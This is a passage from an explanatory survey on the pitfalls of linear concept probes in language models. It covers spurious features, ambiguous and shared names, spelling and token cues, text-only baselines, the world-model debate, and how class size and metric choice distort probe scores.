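- The concept features alone can classify every training row correctly with a linear rule.
- Take the best classifier that uses only the concept features. On the rows closest to its boundary, the other features also separate the two labels.
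- The vectors are fixed and centred on zero, so the classifier needs no constant.

Under these assumptions, a max-margin classifier trained on the whole vector always puts some weight on the other features, even if they predict the label only for the few rows nearest the boundary.

The reason is geometric. Write the labels as y = 1 and y = −1, and let u be the weights of the concept-only classifier, scaled to length 1. Its margin γ is the smallest value of y(u · h) over the training rows. Now tilt the weights slightly towards a direction v, also of length 1, that separates the closest rows using the other features:

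w = √(1 − ε²) u + ε v

For a row at the old margin, the score in the correct direction becomes √(1 − ε²) γ + ε y(v · h). The first term shrinks by only about ε²γ/2, while the second grows in proportion to ε, so the gain is larger than the loss for a small enough ε. Rows further from the boundary still score above γ, so the margin as a whole increases. Training therefore cannot select the concept-only classifier.

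In an invented example with two features, the city closest to the decision boundary has a city feature of 1 and a name feature of 0.5, and the closest non-city has −1 and −0.5. Using the city feature alone gives a margin of 1. Weights of about 0.89 on the city feature and 0.45 on the name feature give a margin of 1.12, so training that maximises the margin produces these weights, although both classifiers get every training row right. A held-out city such as *Bath* might have a city feature of 0.3 and a name feature of −0.8. The city feature alone would classify it correctly, but the mixed weights give it a score of 0.89 × 0.3 − 0.45 × 0.8, or about −0.09, so the probe classifies it as a non-city.

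The negative set also matters, because it determines which rows lie closest to the boundary. If the closest non-city in the example were a first name with a name feature of +0.5, extra weight on that feature would help the city and hurt the first name by the same amount, so the best weight would be zero. The paper proves that, with a single concept feature, the assumption about the closest rows is both necessary and sufficient. Negatives that share the unwanted feature with the class can therefore stop the probe from using it, provided that some of them are among the rows closest to the boundary.

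It is less clear how much this matters in practice, because the theorem shows only that the weight is not zero, and it could be very small. Real activations rarely divide into clean groups of features. Concept probes also usually minimise the logistic loss, though according to the paper this converges to the max-margin solution on separable data, under mild conditions, if training continues indefinitely. The penalty on large weights probably also favours a nonzero weight, since spreading a weight over two correlated features is penalised less than concentrating it on one.

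The researchers tested the idea indirectly, using a method that trains a probe for a concept, deletes the probe's direction from the vectors, and repeats. They applied it to classifiers for another task that did not use the concept. If the probes had relied only on the concept, the deletions should have left those classifiers unharmed. In one test, the task was to detect contradictions between pairs of sentences, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as *never*. Other tests used tweets and synthetic sentences.

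On the sentence pairs, the deletions eventually reduced task accuracy to chance whenever the two labels were correlated, but not when they were unrelated. On the two sets of tweets, accuracy fell below 60% when the labels were correlated. On the synthetic sentences, it fell to 50% even without a correlation, though it fell faster as the correlation grew. Repeated deletion can eventually destroy any representation, so the drop in accuracy is weak evidence about the probes, and its dependence on correlation is much better evidence.

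The paper also proposes a *spuriousness score*, which a city probe could use. It looks only at rows where the usual association breaks, here cities whose usual meaning is not a name and names that are not cities:

spuriousness = |1 − (accuracy of the probe) / (accuracy of a clean probe)|

The researcher trains the clean probe on rows that all have the same value for the unwanted label, for example only names. If the ordinary probe were right on 76% of the difficult rows and the clean one on 95%, the score would be 0.2. This method requires someone to label every row for the unwanted property first.

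### Evidence from systems that label names

The clearest evidence about real shared names comes from *named-entity recognition*, the task of finding names in text and labelling them as people, places or organisations. In *Context-aware Adversarial Training for Name Regularity Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) collected Wikipedia sentences in which a name refers to an unexpected type of entity. In these sentences, *Obama* is a city in Japan, *Gonzales* is a city in Louisiana, and *Madrid* is a politician who won a campaign in 1978.

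They started from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the things that share a name. They kept a sentence if a standard tagger confidently mislabelled the name while another tagger, which used only the surrounding words, got it right. This gave 5,275 sentences in which the context is informative and the name is misleading. A control set of 5,192 sentences uses the same names in easy cases, such as *Obama* the president. These are F1 scores for systems trained on CoNLL-2003, a standard collection of news text:

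| System | Standard test | Misleading names | Control sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flair vectors with a separate classifier | 93.0 | 27.6 | 99.6 |
| BERT vectors with a separate classifier | 91.9 | 38.3 | 98.1 |
| BERT-large, with its own weights retrained | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |

The system with the best standard score does worst on misleading names, so an ordinary test set can completely fail to reveal the problem. Neither switching from BERT-base to BERT-large nor training on a dataset four times as large made a difference. Adding noise to the names' vectors during training, which made the names a less reliable cue, raised scores on misleading names by about 13 points and left standard scores unchanged.

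A separate classifier on BERT's vectors is the closest of these systems to a probe, although it is larger and reads whole sentences. It relied on the name far more often than the retrained BERT did. This suggests that a classifier can rely on the name even when the context makes the correct label clear, but it does not prove that the original vectors contained everything the retrained model used. The scores are also a poor guide to how often such errors occur in ordinary text, because Ghaddar and colleagues chose sentences that one tagger had already mislabelled.

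In *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) tested 12 newer language models on about 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, mineral, bacterium or syndrome. *Albanir*, for example, is a Brazilian name that resembles *Albania*. They put the names into short texts that would suit either a person or a thing, and asked the models to find the personal information. Recall was 20–40% lower than for 200 popular American first names.

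Pham and colleagues removed every name that exactly matched a non-human entity, so their test covers names that resemble those of other entities but not names that are shared with them. The comparison also confounds resemblance with rarity, because the baseline names are all very common. Still, in their plot of word vectors from an embedding model, popular first names form a distinct cluster, while the unusual names are scattered and often sit in small groups near the things they resemble. A negative set of popular first names may therefore train a probe to reject *James* and *Mary* but not people's names in general.

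### Personal names in lists from WordNet

Some word lists in *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* contain personal names, even though their classes have nothing to do with people. The animal list includes *tom* and *jack*, the fruit list *jonathan* and *baldwin*, and the vehicle list *sam* and *bob*. All six are among the 20 most frequent words on their lists, which have between 178 and 250 entries.

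The researchers took single words from anywhere below a category's root in WordNet, so a word can qualify through a rare meaning. The paper does not list the qualifying meanings, but most are easy to guess. A tom is a male cat, a jack is a male donkey, Jonathan and Baldwin are varieties of apple, and a bob is a kind of sled. *Sam* is probably the abbreviation for surface-to-air missile.

Taking only the most frequent words can help avoid obscure vocabulary, but it may also select the words whose labels fit worst. The animal list begins with *world*, *man* and *game*, which suggests that the ranking counts every use of a word, not just its use for an animal. *Tom* would then rank highly because so many people have that name.

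The sentence containing the words may reduce the effect. The model receives "I thought about the tom", where the article and the lower-case letter both make the animal a more likely meaning than the person. The paper does not measure how much these cues help.

The paper is mainly about a method for editing a model's weights so that words of the same category lie closer together. It measures this by purity, which here means the average share of a word's eight nearest neighbours that have the same label, not the cluster purity in the previous section. If *tom*, *jonathan* and *sam* lie close together as first names, each has neighbours with the wrong label. The researchers write that not curating the word lists by meaning lowers the purity a model can reach, but they do not estimate by how much. They plan to curate the lists in future work.

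They also varied the number of categories. A language model chose the edits in one set of runs, and a fixed rule chose them in another. These are the average changes in purity on held-out words in new sentences, over six runs each:

| Categories | Words used to choose edits | Edits by a language model | Edits by a fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 700 | +0.021 | +0.049 |
| 8 | 1,359 | +0.018 | +0.018 |
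| 16 | 2,369 | −0.006 | +0.007 |

With 16 categories, the language model's edits lowered purity in five of the six runs. The researchers suggest three causes, which they did not test separately: an edit could pass their test by improving a different measure, the language model was shown only six of the 120 pairs of categories, and words with several meanings made the categories overlap more.

Ambiguous words are probably not the whole explanation. The fixed rule used the same lists, and its average change stayed slightly positive. The four-category runs also had the largest gains, and they appear to have used animals, fruit, vehicles and tools, which already include *tom*, *jonathan* and *sam*. The experiment measured how edits change the distances between words, and the researchers trained no category probe, so the results don't show how these names would affect a probe's accuracy.

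The purity of the unedited models is another reason for caution. It averaged about 0.66 across the eight categories, but emotions scored 0.80 to 0.90 even though their list includes *thing*, *fire* and *weight*. Words can evidently lie close together without all being good examples of their label. Countries scored highest, at 0.94 to 0.98. Their list contains *North* and *Union* as well as *France* and *Japan*, and it is the only one of the eight whose printed examples mostly begin with a capital letter.

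## Spelling cues and shared tokens

A probe could separate most countries from most fruit in the word lists of *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* by the capital letter alone. Language names often end in *-ish*, *-ese* or *-ian*, city names in *-ville* or *-burg*, and organisation names contain words such as *Inc* or *University*. Held-out words follow the same patterns, so a probe that relies on spelling will also do well on them.

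### What form alone can achieve

The invented list of 1,000 rows gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose that 22 of its 40 languages have one of the three endings, and so do 14 other words, such as *radish*, *cheese* and *Brian*. Suppose also that 48 of the 400 cities end in *-ville*, *-burg* or *-ton*, along with 12 other words such as *cotton*, and that 48 of the 160 organisations contain a telltale word that no other row has. Three simple rules would then score as follows:

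| Class | Rule | Recall | Precision | Accuracy | Accuracy of always "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Languages | Ends in *-ish*, *-ese* or *-ian* | 55% | 61% | 96.8% | 96.0% |
| Cities | Ends in *-ville*, *-burg* or *-ton* | 12% | 80% | 63.6% | 60.0% |
| Organisations | Contains *Inc*, *University* or similar | 30% | 100% | 88.8% | 84.0% |

None of the rules improves accuracy by much, but the language rule finds more than half of its class. A probe that combined these cues with equally good information about all three concepts would probably have its highest recall on languages.

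An institution with *University* in its name is nearly always a university, whereas the *-ish* shared by *radish* and *Danish* is a coincidence. Someone who has never heard of the University of Tartu could reasonably infer from its name that it is a university. A probe's success on such names is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned anything about the institutions. The same inference fails for University Park, a city in Texas.

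A capital letter works much like the any-name rule in the previous section. It separates cities from common nouns but not from other names.

Changing the capitalisation to remove this cue can damage the representation. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, found that location probes became less accurate when place names were written entirely in capitals. They suspect that unusual capitals interfere with the early layers, which assemble tokens into words. A lower score on altered text therefore doesn't prove that the probe had been using the capital letter.

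The space before a word can also reveal its label. Many tokenizers, including GPT-J's, attach the preceding space to a word, so *Paris* in the middle of a sentence and *Paris* at the start of a text are different tokens with different starting vectors. If a researcher takes the cities from sentences and the negatives from a bare list, a probe can separate the two classes using the space alone.

Rare names usually split into more tokens than common nouns do, and the number of tokens affects the vector. GPT-2 adds a vector for each token's position, so the vector at a name's last token partly reflects how many tokens came before it. Averaging over a name's tokens instead tends to pull the vector toward the overall mean. If the tokens' deviations from that mean are independent and of similar size, the average of k tokens deviates about 1/√k as much as a single token does. A four-token name would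 then lie about half as far from the mean as a one-token word, and a linear probe would tend to give it a less extreme score regardless of its meaning.

### How much spelling the vectors contain

Language models receive tokens rather than letters, but the vector for *Danish* may still reflect how the word ends. The GPT-J letter probes were an early sign of this. In a post on the forum LessWrong, MW and JB described training 26 linear probes on GPT-J's starting vectors, one for each possible first letter. For each token, they chose the letter whose probe direction was most similar to the token's vector. This letter was correct for about 98.7% of tokens, compared with about 96.7% when they asked GPT-J for the first letter, with two worked examples in the prompt.

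They used a set of 46,893 tokens containing only letters and optional leading spaces, and apparently scored the probes on tokens from the probes' own training data. But a probe with 4,096 weights can't memorise nearly that many tokens, so the figure is probably not badly inflated. MW and JB also report that linear probes can detect capitalisation, leading spaces, the number of letters and endings such as *-ing*, with varying success. A probe for languages could presumably detect *-ish* in the same way.

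Information about spelling is also hard to remove from a token's vector. When MW and JB deleted the direction for the token's first letter, GPT-J still named the right letter about 94.5% of the time. When they reversed the vector's component along that direction, GPT-J was wrong for 25.2% of tokens, and 91% of its wrong answers were other letters in the same token. The directions evidently have some connection to how the model spells.

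*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, from June 2026, tests how well linear probes can recover the input token from the vector at its position, in models including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Accuracy fell from the earliest layers to the middle of the network and partly recovered later, as it did for word senses, then declined again near the end. This pattern is less orderly than it would be if deeper layers steadily replaced a word's form with its meaning.

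In a second test, the researchers compared a sentence with a paraphrase and with a distractor that used nearly the same words but meant something else. For "the dog chased the cat", a distractor might be "the cat chased the dog". The model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Failures became less common in the deeper layers but did not disappear. They were most common in the middle layers, where the input token was hardest to recover. A layer may therefore still have surface effects even when a probe fails to identify the token there.

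Models trained specifically to score similarity of meaning were almost perfect when the distractor changed only a name, but often failed when it changed a colour or a spatial relation. These results are for whole sentences that share words. They give some reason to expect surface form to have an effect at every depth, but they don't show how much the ending *-ville* adds to a city probe's score.

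### Names that share a token

*San Francisco* and *San Diego* both begin with the token *San*. If the preceding text is the same, the vectors at *San* are identical in every layer of a model that processes text from left to right, so a probe that uses only the first token cannot distinguish the two names.

A city probe may not need to distinguish two cities whose names begin with *New*, since both have the same label. *New York* and *New Balance*, a shoe company, are more of a problem because they have the same first-token vector but opposite labels. If a list has nine cities and three organisations whose names begin with *New*, a first-token probe gives all twelve the same answer and gets at least three wrong.

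Shared tokens can also raise the score. If *San Francisco* is in the training set and *San Diego* is in the test set, the probe has already trained on the test vector with its correct label. Splitting by word does not prevent this, because the two names are different strings.

The vector at a name's last token can reflect the whole name, but names also share endings. If a tokenizer treats *ville* as a separate token, *Nashville* and *Knoxville* have the same starting vector at their last token, and a probe can easily detect the ending in the network's earliest layers.

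Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023), in *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, dealt with a version of the first-token problem. They started from a method by Hernandez and colleagues for relations such as "Paris is located in the country of France". It fits a linear map from the vector s of the subject (*Paris*) to the vector o of the object (*France*):

o = Ws + b

The original method used only the object's first token, so it could not distinguish *Bill Gates* from *Bill Clinton*. Chanin and her or his co-authors' remedy was simple: they averaged the vectors of all the object's tokens. They then ran the map backwards, using an approximate inverse W†, to find a direction for each object among the subject vectors:

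v = W†(o − b), scaled to length 1

The probe assigns a new subject to the object whose direction has the largest dot product with the subject's vector. *Lyon*, for example, should score highest on the direction for "located in France".

With Llama-2-7B, this method had an accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for a version that used only the first token. With GPT-J, the accuracies were 0.81 and 0.78. But the first-token version also read the object at the model's final layer, while the full method read it at an earlier one, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from averaging the tokens.

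For GPT-J, only 47 of about 2,155 test items had an object with more than one token, so most of its three-point gain probably comes from the change of layer. However, the scores are averages over relations, so a few items in a small relation could still have a large effect. For Llama-2-7B, 933 of 3,326 items had multi-token objects. Reading an earlier layer in that model helped with both single-token and multi-token objects, but it helped more with the multi-token ones.

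### Text-only baselines

A *text-only baseline* is a classifier that is given the text, or simple statistics about its words, but not the activations of the model under study. Its score gives a rough idea of how well the probe could have done without the model.

*Character n-grams* are overlapping runs of letters. With runs of three, *Danish* becomes *dan*, *ani*, *nis* and *ish*, and a classifier can learn that *ish* is common in the names of languages. A *bag of words* records which words a text contains but not their order. It is almost useless for lists of single words, because a held-out *Lisbon* shares no word with any training row. Beating it on such a list therefore means little, and character n-grams are a much better test of spelling. Static word vectors contain associations between words, so a classifier trained on them can recognise cities whose names are not spelled like those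 of other cities.

*Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, October 2026) compared probes with several such baselines, using labels for capability requirements rather than word classes. For each user request, three probes predicted whether it needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in the world, such as making a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right, which random guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time.

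The researchers trained the probes and the baselines on the same 1,600 requests and tested them on 920 others. They also wrote 220 requests with misleading cues. One of these includes the report title "Current Stock", which suggests that the answer requires looking up live data, but the number of cables needed for the answer is already in the request.

| Classifier | Main test | Misleading cues |
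|---|---|---|
| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02% | 60.45% |
| Bag of words | 83.26% | 38.64% |
| Word and character n-grams | 85.98% | 35.91% |
| Vectors from E5, a separate text-embedding model | 84.13% | 37.27% |

The probe's 94% on the main test is less impressive given that a bag-of-words baseline scores 83%. The gap doubles on the misleading requests, which is good evidence that the probe uses something the baselines lack. But the probe's accuracy also falls by about 34 points, either because it relies on some of the same cues or because these requests are harder for other reasons. Probes on three other models had similar scores on both tests.

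The results for the separate labels are more informative. On misleading requests about processing, the probe was right 67.1% of the time and the bag of words 44.3%, which is worse than chance, as one would expect if the cues pointed to the wrong label. For changes to the world, the probe scored 97.3% and the bag of words 79.5%. Choo and colleagues labelled this property by the literal verb in the request, so *book* counts as a change and *find* does not. Because this makes a surface cue part of the label's definition, even a perfect score could not distinguish the property from the cue.

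### Locations, dates and word associations

The dispute over whether language models contain maps of the world depends on static vectors. Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets, each with about 20,000 to 40,000 items: places in the world, the United States and New York City, historical figures, works of art and entertainment, and news headlines. They ran each item through Llama-2 models and trained linear probes on the last token's vector to predict its location or date. For the largest model, R² was 0.91 for places in the world, 0.36 for New York City and 0.84 for the year in which a historical figure died. They concluded that language models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models".

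They also raised an objection to their own result. Suppose that the model has one feature for each country and nothing else about location. A probe could multiply each feature by that country's latitude and add up the products:

predicted latitude = Σ (latitude of country c) × (1 if the place is in c, otherwise 0)

This would put every place near the centre of its country and give a high R², but the probe would have learned the countries' locations from its training labels rather than found them in the model.

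To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured error as the share of all predictions that landed closer to its true location than its own prediction did, where 0.5 is chance. For the 7-billion-parameter model, this error rose from 0.071 to 0.170 when the place's country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction relative to other places, but not in the right position. They took this as weak evidence that the model itself represents location, and acknowledged that features for larger regions could produce the same pattern.

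Barenholtz responded in March 2026 with *World Properties without World Models*. The first version of the paper applied the same kind of probe to two sets of static vectors, GloVe and Word2Vec, for 100 cities. R² was 0.71 for latitude and 0.78 for longitude with GloVe, and 0.66 and 0.87 with Word2Vec. For the birth years of 194 historical figures, R² was about 0.5 and the average error was roughly 350 years, so the probe could separate antiquity from modern times but not much more.

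The signal seems to come from the words associated with each city. Vectors for warmer cities were closer to *dengue* and *coconut*, and those for colder cities were closer to *chemist* and *violinist*. When Barenholtz removed 20 of GloVe's 300 dimensions, chosen to capture country names, R² for latitude fell by 0.41. Removing 105 dimensions chosen to cover six topics, including countries and climate, left R² at 0.27, while removing 105 random ones lowered it by only 0.05. Country information, the explanation Gurnee and Tegmark had worried about, therefore accounts for much of the static vectors' performance.

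With 100 cities, the test set had only about 20, and Gurnee and Tegmark had used entirely different data. A later revision of the paper fixed this by testing all the representations on their places and historical figures:

| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, degrees | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.48 / 0.55 | 12 / 34 | 0.50 | 174 |
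| Word2Vec | 0.56 / 0.60 | 11 / 30 | 0.43 | 191 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.75 / 0.79 | 5 / 13 | 0.68 | 139 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.89 | 3 / 8 | 0.78 | 101 |

The language models have a clear advantage, much larger than it appeared in the small first study. Part of it may come from how the baseline treats names. Its vector for *New York* is the average of the vectors for *new* and *york*, so it mixes in the English city and a very common adjective. Spelling may matter too. On places with their own Wikipedia-based vector, fastText, which builds word vectors partly from character n-grams, scored 0.59 and 0.62, against 0.48 and 0.55 for GloVe. The two may also differ in their training text, so this is only suggestive.

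Barenholtz also removed everything in Llama-2-7B's activations that a linear map could predict from a place's country. R² fell to about zero, which was nearly inevitable because most of the variation in location is between countries. Within countries, a new probe's predictions still correlated with true latitude and longitude, at 0.55 and 0.53. After he also removed what the static GloVe vectors could predict, the correlations were 0.46 and 0.39. The model therefore seems to encode some detailed geography that a linear map can't predict from those vectors.

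But it is not a map of the whole globe. When Barenholtz left a continent out of the training data, the probes failed badly on all four representations. With the Americas left out, the median error in longitude was 142 degrees for GloVe and 153 for Llama-2-7B. Leaving out a continent is a harsher test than leaving out one country, because the country's neighbours remain in the training data.

### Two readings of a strong baseline

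If a baseline scores nearly as well as the probe, one objection is that the probe result is uninformative, because any system that tracks which words occur together could pick up the same associations from the text, and the score gives no reason to credit the model with more than that. This is a good objection to the claim that a probe has found a world model.

The other response is that the language model has learned the same information from the same source, since static vectors are also trained on text. Their success shows that the information is easy to learn, not that the language model lacks it. Barenholtz accepts that probe results are consistent with both readings. He proposes that researchers test static vectors on the same items and report how large the model's advantage is and what kind of information it consists of.

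The second reading seems right when a baseline of static vectors matches the probe on a class such as "city", where word associations are arguably part of the meaning. It is much less convincing when a baseline of character n-grams matches the probe. The model may then have learned which strings end in *-ish*, and the list gives no evidence that it can tell languages from other words with that ending.

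The probe and the baseline can score equally while using different information, so it helps to compare their errors. Suppose each is right on 90% of 200 test words, making 20 errors. If the errors were unrelated, they would have about two in common. If they share 18, the probe is probably using much the same cues as the baseline. If the probe accepts *Swahili* and rejects *radish*, but the n-gram baseline gets both wrong, the probe is using something besides the ending.

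## How class size and the number of classes change the score

Ambiguous words and spelling cues affect what a probe detects, whereas class sizes can change its score even when it detects the same thing. Suppose one probe recognises 90% of languages, another recognises 90% of cities, and both have the same false-alarm rate. On a list with 40 languages and 400 cities, the two probes can still have different accuracies.

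*Class size* means the number of distinct words in a class. It limits how many words are available for training and testing, and together with the negative set it determines the base rate. The number of classes matters when one classifier chooses among several labels, because guessing is easier with 3 options than with 30. Repeated occurrences of a word don't increase class size, since extra sentences add rows to the dataset but no new words.

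Extra sentences can change the base rate, though. If a researcher collects 20 sentences for each city on the invented list and 5 for every other word, 8,000 of the 11,000 rows are about cities. The base rate for cities rises from 40% to 73%, although the word list is the same.

### The same probe on classes of different sizes

Let π be the base rate, r the recall, and f the *false-positive rate*, which is the share of non-members that the probe accepts. Then:

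accuracy = πr + (1 − π)(1 − f)

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

balanced accuracy = (r + 1 − f) / 2

Accuracy is a weighted average of the probe's success on members and on non-members, and for a small class nearly all the weight is on the non-members. Balanced accuracy gives the two groups equal weight, so π does not appear in it. The table shows a probe with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate on three classes from the invented list:

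| | Languages | Organisations | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 4% | 16% | 40% |
| Members accepted | 36 of 40 | 144 of 160 | 360 of 400 |
| Non-members accepted | 48 of 960 | 42 of 840 | 30 of 600 |
| Accuracy of always "no" | 96.0% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Accuracy | 94.8% | 94.2% | 93.0% |
| Precision | 42.9% | 77.4% | 92.3% |
| F1 | 58.1% | 83.2% | 91.1% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% |

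Accuracy is highest for languages, precision and F1 are highest for cities, and balanced accuracy is the same for all three. The language probe is less accurate than a rule that always answers "no", but the 84 words it accepts include 36 of the 40 languages, whereas 84 words picked at random would include only three or four.

A probe beats the "no" rule only if it gives more correct yes answers than false ones, that is, if its precision is above 50%. At 90% recall, the language probe needs a false-positive rate below 3.75% to do this, while the city probe needs one below 60%.

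These differences come from the base rate, not the number of languages. If the researcher kept all 40 languages but only 60 randomly chosen negatives, the probe would label about 36 of the languages and 3 of the other words as languages. Its accuracy would be 93.0% and its precision 92.3%, the same as for cities.

Balanced accuracy is independent of the base rate only if recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, and changing the word list can alter both. Suppose someone adds 960 common nouns to the language probe's negatives and the probe rejects them all. The false-positive rate halves to 2.5%, and balanced accuracy rises to 93.75%. Precision stays at 42.9% because the probe accepts the same 84 words. Adding easy negatives therefore raises balanced accuracy without changing the probe.

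Retraining on a different base rate can also change recall. If a logistic regression fits the data well, changing the base rate π mostly shifts its constant b, by the difference in the log odds, log(π / (1 − π)). The log odds are about −0.41 at a base rate of 40% and −3.18 at 4%. A word that scores 2 on the 40% list (a probability of 0.88) would score about −0.77 on the 4% list (a probability of 0.32). The probe would then reject the word, even though the weights w and the word's vector have not changed. A small class can therefore have low recall only because the cutoff of 0.5 is too strict for it.

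### Scores that do not depend on a cutoff

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a cutoff. It is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen member of the class higher than a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting as half. A random ranking gives 0.5 and a perfect one gives 1. Changing the constant b doesn't affect AUROC, because it shifts every score equally.

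*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) compared measures for six models at different base rates. AUROC stayed almost flat, with small fluctuations when the class was extremely rare. Accuracy followed a curve, F1 rose with the base rate, and even recall changed steadily at the 0.5 cutoff, as expected from the calculation with the constant.

A probe can have a high AUROC but poor precision. Suppose a language probe ranks 19 non-languages first, then all 40 languages, then everything else. Each language outranks 941 of the 960 non-languages, so the AUROC is 0.98, but precision among the top 19 words is zero.

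*Average precision*, the mean of the precision at each rank where a class member appears, reveals this problem. In this example it is only 0.47. A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate, which is about 0.04 for languages and 0.40 for cities. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, gives a simulated case of a rare class with an AUROC of 0.95 and an average precision of 0.32.

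Researchers often recommend the precision-based measure for rare classes. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues against this as a general rule, because a measure's purpose determines whether it should depend on the base rate. That seems right for concept probes. AUROC is the better summary for testing whether a model's vectors separate language names from other words. Precision matters more when someone wants to use the probe to find language names in a text, and the researcher should measure it at that text's base rate, which will rarely be 4%.

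### When recall and accuracy rank classes differently

The name collisions from the invented list show how class size can reverse a ranking. The probes there missed 20 organisations, 30 cities and 1 language because the person sense was dominant. If they made no other errors, the scores would be:

| Class | Missed | Recall | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 20 of 160 | 87.5% | 98.0% | 93.75% |
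| Cities | 30 of 400 | 92.5% | 97.0% | 96.25% |
| Languages | 1 of 40 | 97.5% | 99.9% | 98.75% |

The organisation probe has higher accuracy than the city probe, but its recall is five points lower. With no false positives, the loss of accuracy is π(1 − r), where π is the class's share of the list and r is the recall. Missing 12.5% of the organisations, which make up 16% of the list, therefore lowers accuracy by two points, while missing 7.5% of the cities, which make up 40%, lowers it by three. Someone who reports only accuracy could conclude that shared names are a bigger problem for cities, even though an organisation is more likely to be misclassified than a city.

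### Combining scores from several classes

Micro F1 and macro F1 each summarize several probes in a single number. *Micro F1*, the pooled score used in the Wikipedia-link study of ambiguous words, is computed from the totals over all the probes. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores. For the three probes with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, the totals are 540 correct yes answers, 120 false yes answers and 60 misses. Micro F1 is 85.7% and macro F1 is 77.5%. The large city class raises micro F1, while the small language class has a third of the weight in macro F1.

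When a single classifier gives each word exactly one label, micro F1 equals accuracy, as *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) also notes. This is because every wrong answer counts as a false positive for one class and a false negative for another.

People often choose macro F1 to treat all classes equally. It gives each class equal weight, but each class's F1 still depends on precision and therefore on the base rate. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper about using language models as judges, warns that a few errors on the larger class can change macro F1 a great deal. For the language probe, macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for two classes, languages and everything else. With 90% recall and no false positives, it is 97.3%. If the probe also labels 10 of the 960 non-languages as languages, macro F1 falls to 91.5%, while balanced accuracy falls only from 95.0% to 94.5%.

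Macro F1 can also mean two different measures. One averages the F1 scores of the classes. The other averages precision and recall over the classes, then takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. For the language probe in the first table, they give 77.6% and 80.5%. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, cites a proof that they can differ by as much as 50 points. He also checked 42 overview papers from shared tasks, in which research teams compete on the same data, and fewer than a quarter gave a formula for their main measure.

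Opitz prefers macro recall for comparisons that should not depend on class sizes. Macro recall is the unweighted average of the recall scores for each class, and with two classes it equals balanced accuracy. It is also the accuracy the classifier would have if all classes were the same size and its recall on each class stayed the same.

The choice of metric can change which system wins. In a 2017 contest to label tweets as positive, negative or neutral, two systems tied for first place with a macro recall of 68.1%, but the fifth-place system had the highest accuracy of the top eight, at 66.4%. Its recall on the three labels ranged from 64% to 70%, while recall for one of the winners ranged from 51% to 88%. When there are only a few classes, such as cities, languages and organisations, Opitz recommends simply reporting recall for each class.

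### Chance and the number of options

A single classifier that sorts the whole invented list into its five groups can be right 40% of the time by always answering "city". If the list includes only cities, languages and organisations, the same answer is right for 400 of 600 words, or 67%. Macro recall is easier to interpret in such cases because any classifier that ignores its input has an expected score of 1/n with n classes, which is 20% for five classes and 33% for three.

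To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, researchers can rescale the score so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1:

corrected score = (score − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)

This removes what a classifier would gain by guessing, but it does not make the tasks equally hard. With more classes, there are more wrong answers that might score higher than the right one.

To see how large this effect can be, suppose that the right class beats any particular wrong class 99% of the time, and that the scores are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. Accuracy is then about 91% with 18 classes and 71% with 168. Correcting for chance lowers the first figure to 90% and leaves the second at 71%. The gap of about 20 points comes entirely from the number of options, since the vectors distinguish any two classes equally well in both cases. A fair comparison would give both classifiers the same number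 of options, preferably with wrong options that are equally similar to the right answer.

### Places and organisations in Llama 3.1 8B

These problems matter when comparing different kinds of names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's vectors identify the category above a given item. For example, Cairo belongs to Egypt, Egypt to Northern Africa, and Northern Africa to Africa. Toyota is an automotive company, which is a kind of company.

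The method extends the previous section's linear maps for relations such as "located in the country of". The researchers fitted a separate map for each step of each hierarchy, which gave a direction for every possible parent. An item counted as correct only if its vector matched its true parent's direction better than any other parent's.

In Llama 3.1 8B, average accuracy was 0.68 for locations and 0.93 for organisations. This gap alone doesn't show that the model represents organisations much better than places, because the two hierarchies have different shapes. Locations have three steps, and at the lowest one the method has to match each town or other place to the right country. The full dataset has 263 entries at the country level. Organisations have two steps, with 21 types of organisation at the lower one.

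The researchers also removed items for which the model failed a multiple-choice question about the parent. After this filter, the hierarchies and scores for Llama 3.1 8B were:

| Domain | Entries at the parent level, from the lowest step up | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 18, 6 | 0.93 |
| Persons | 33, 6 | 0.89 |
| Organisms | 48, 6 | 0.72 |
| Locations | 168, 22, 5 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 140, 19, 4 | 0.52 |

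Among the three domains with two steps, accuracy falls as the number of parents grows. The two domains with a third step score lowest. Both results are consistent with the number of options affecting accuracy, but five domains are too few to establish that it does.

Differences in chance performance alone explain very little of the 25-point gap between locations and organisations. If every entry were an option, random guessing would average about 8% for locations and 11% for organisations, a difference of 3 points.

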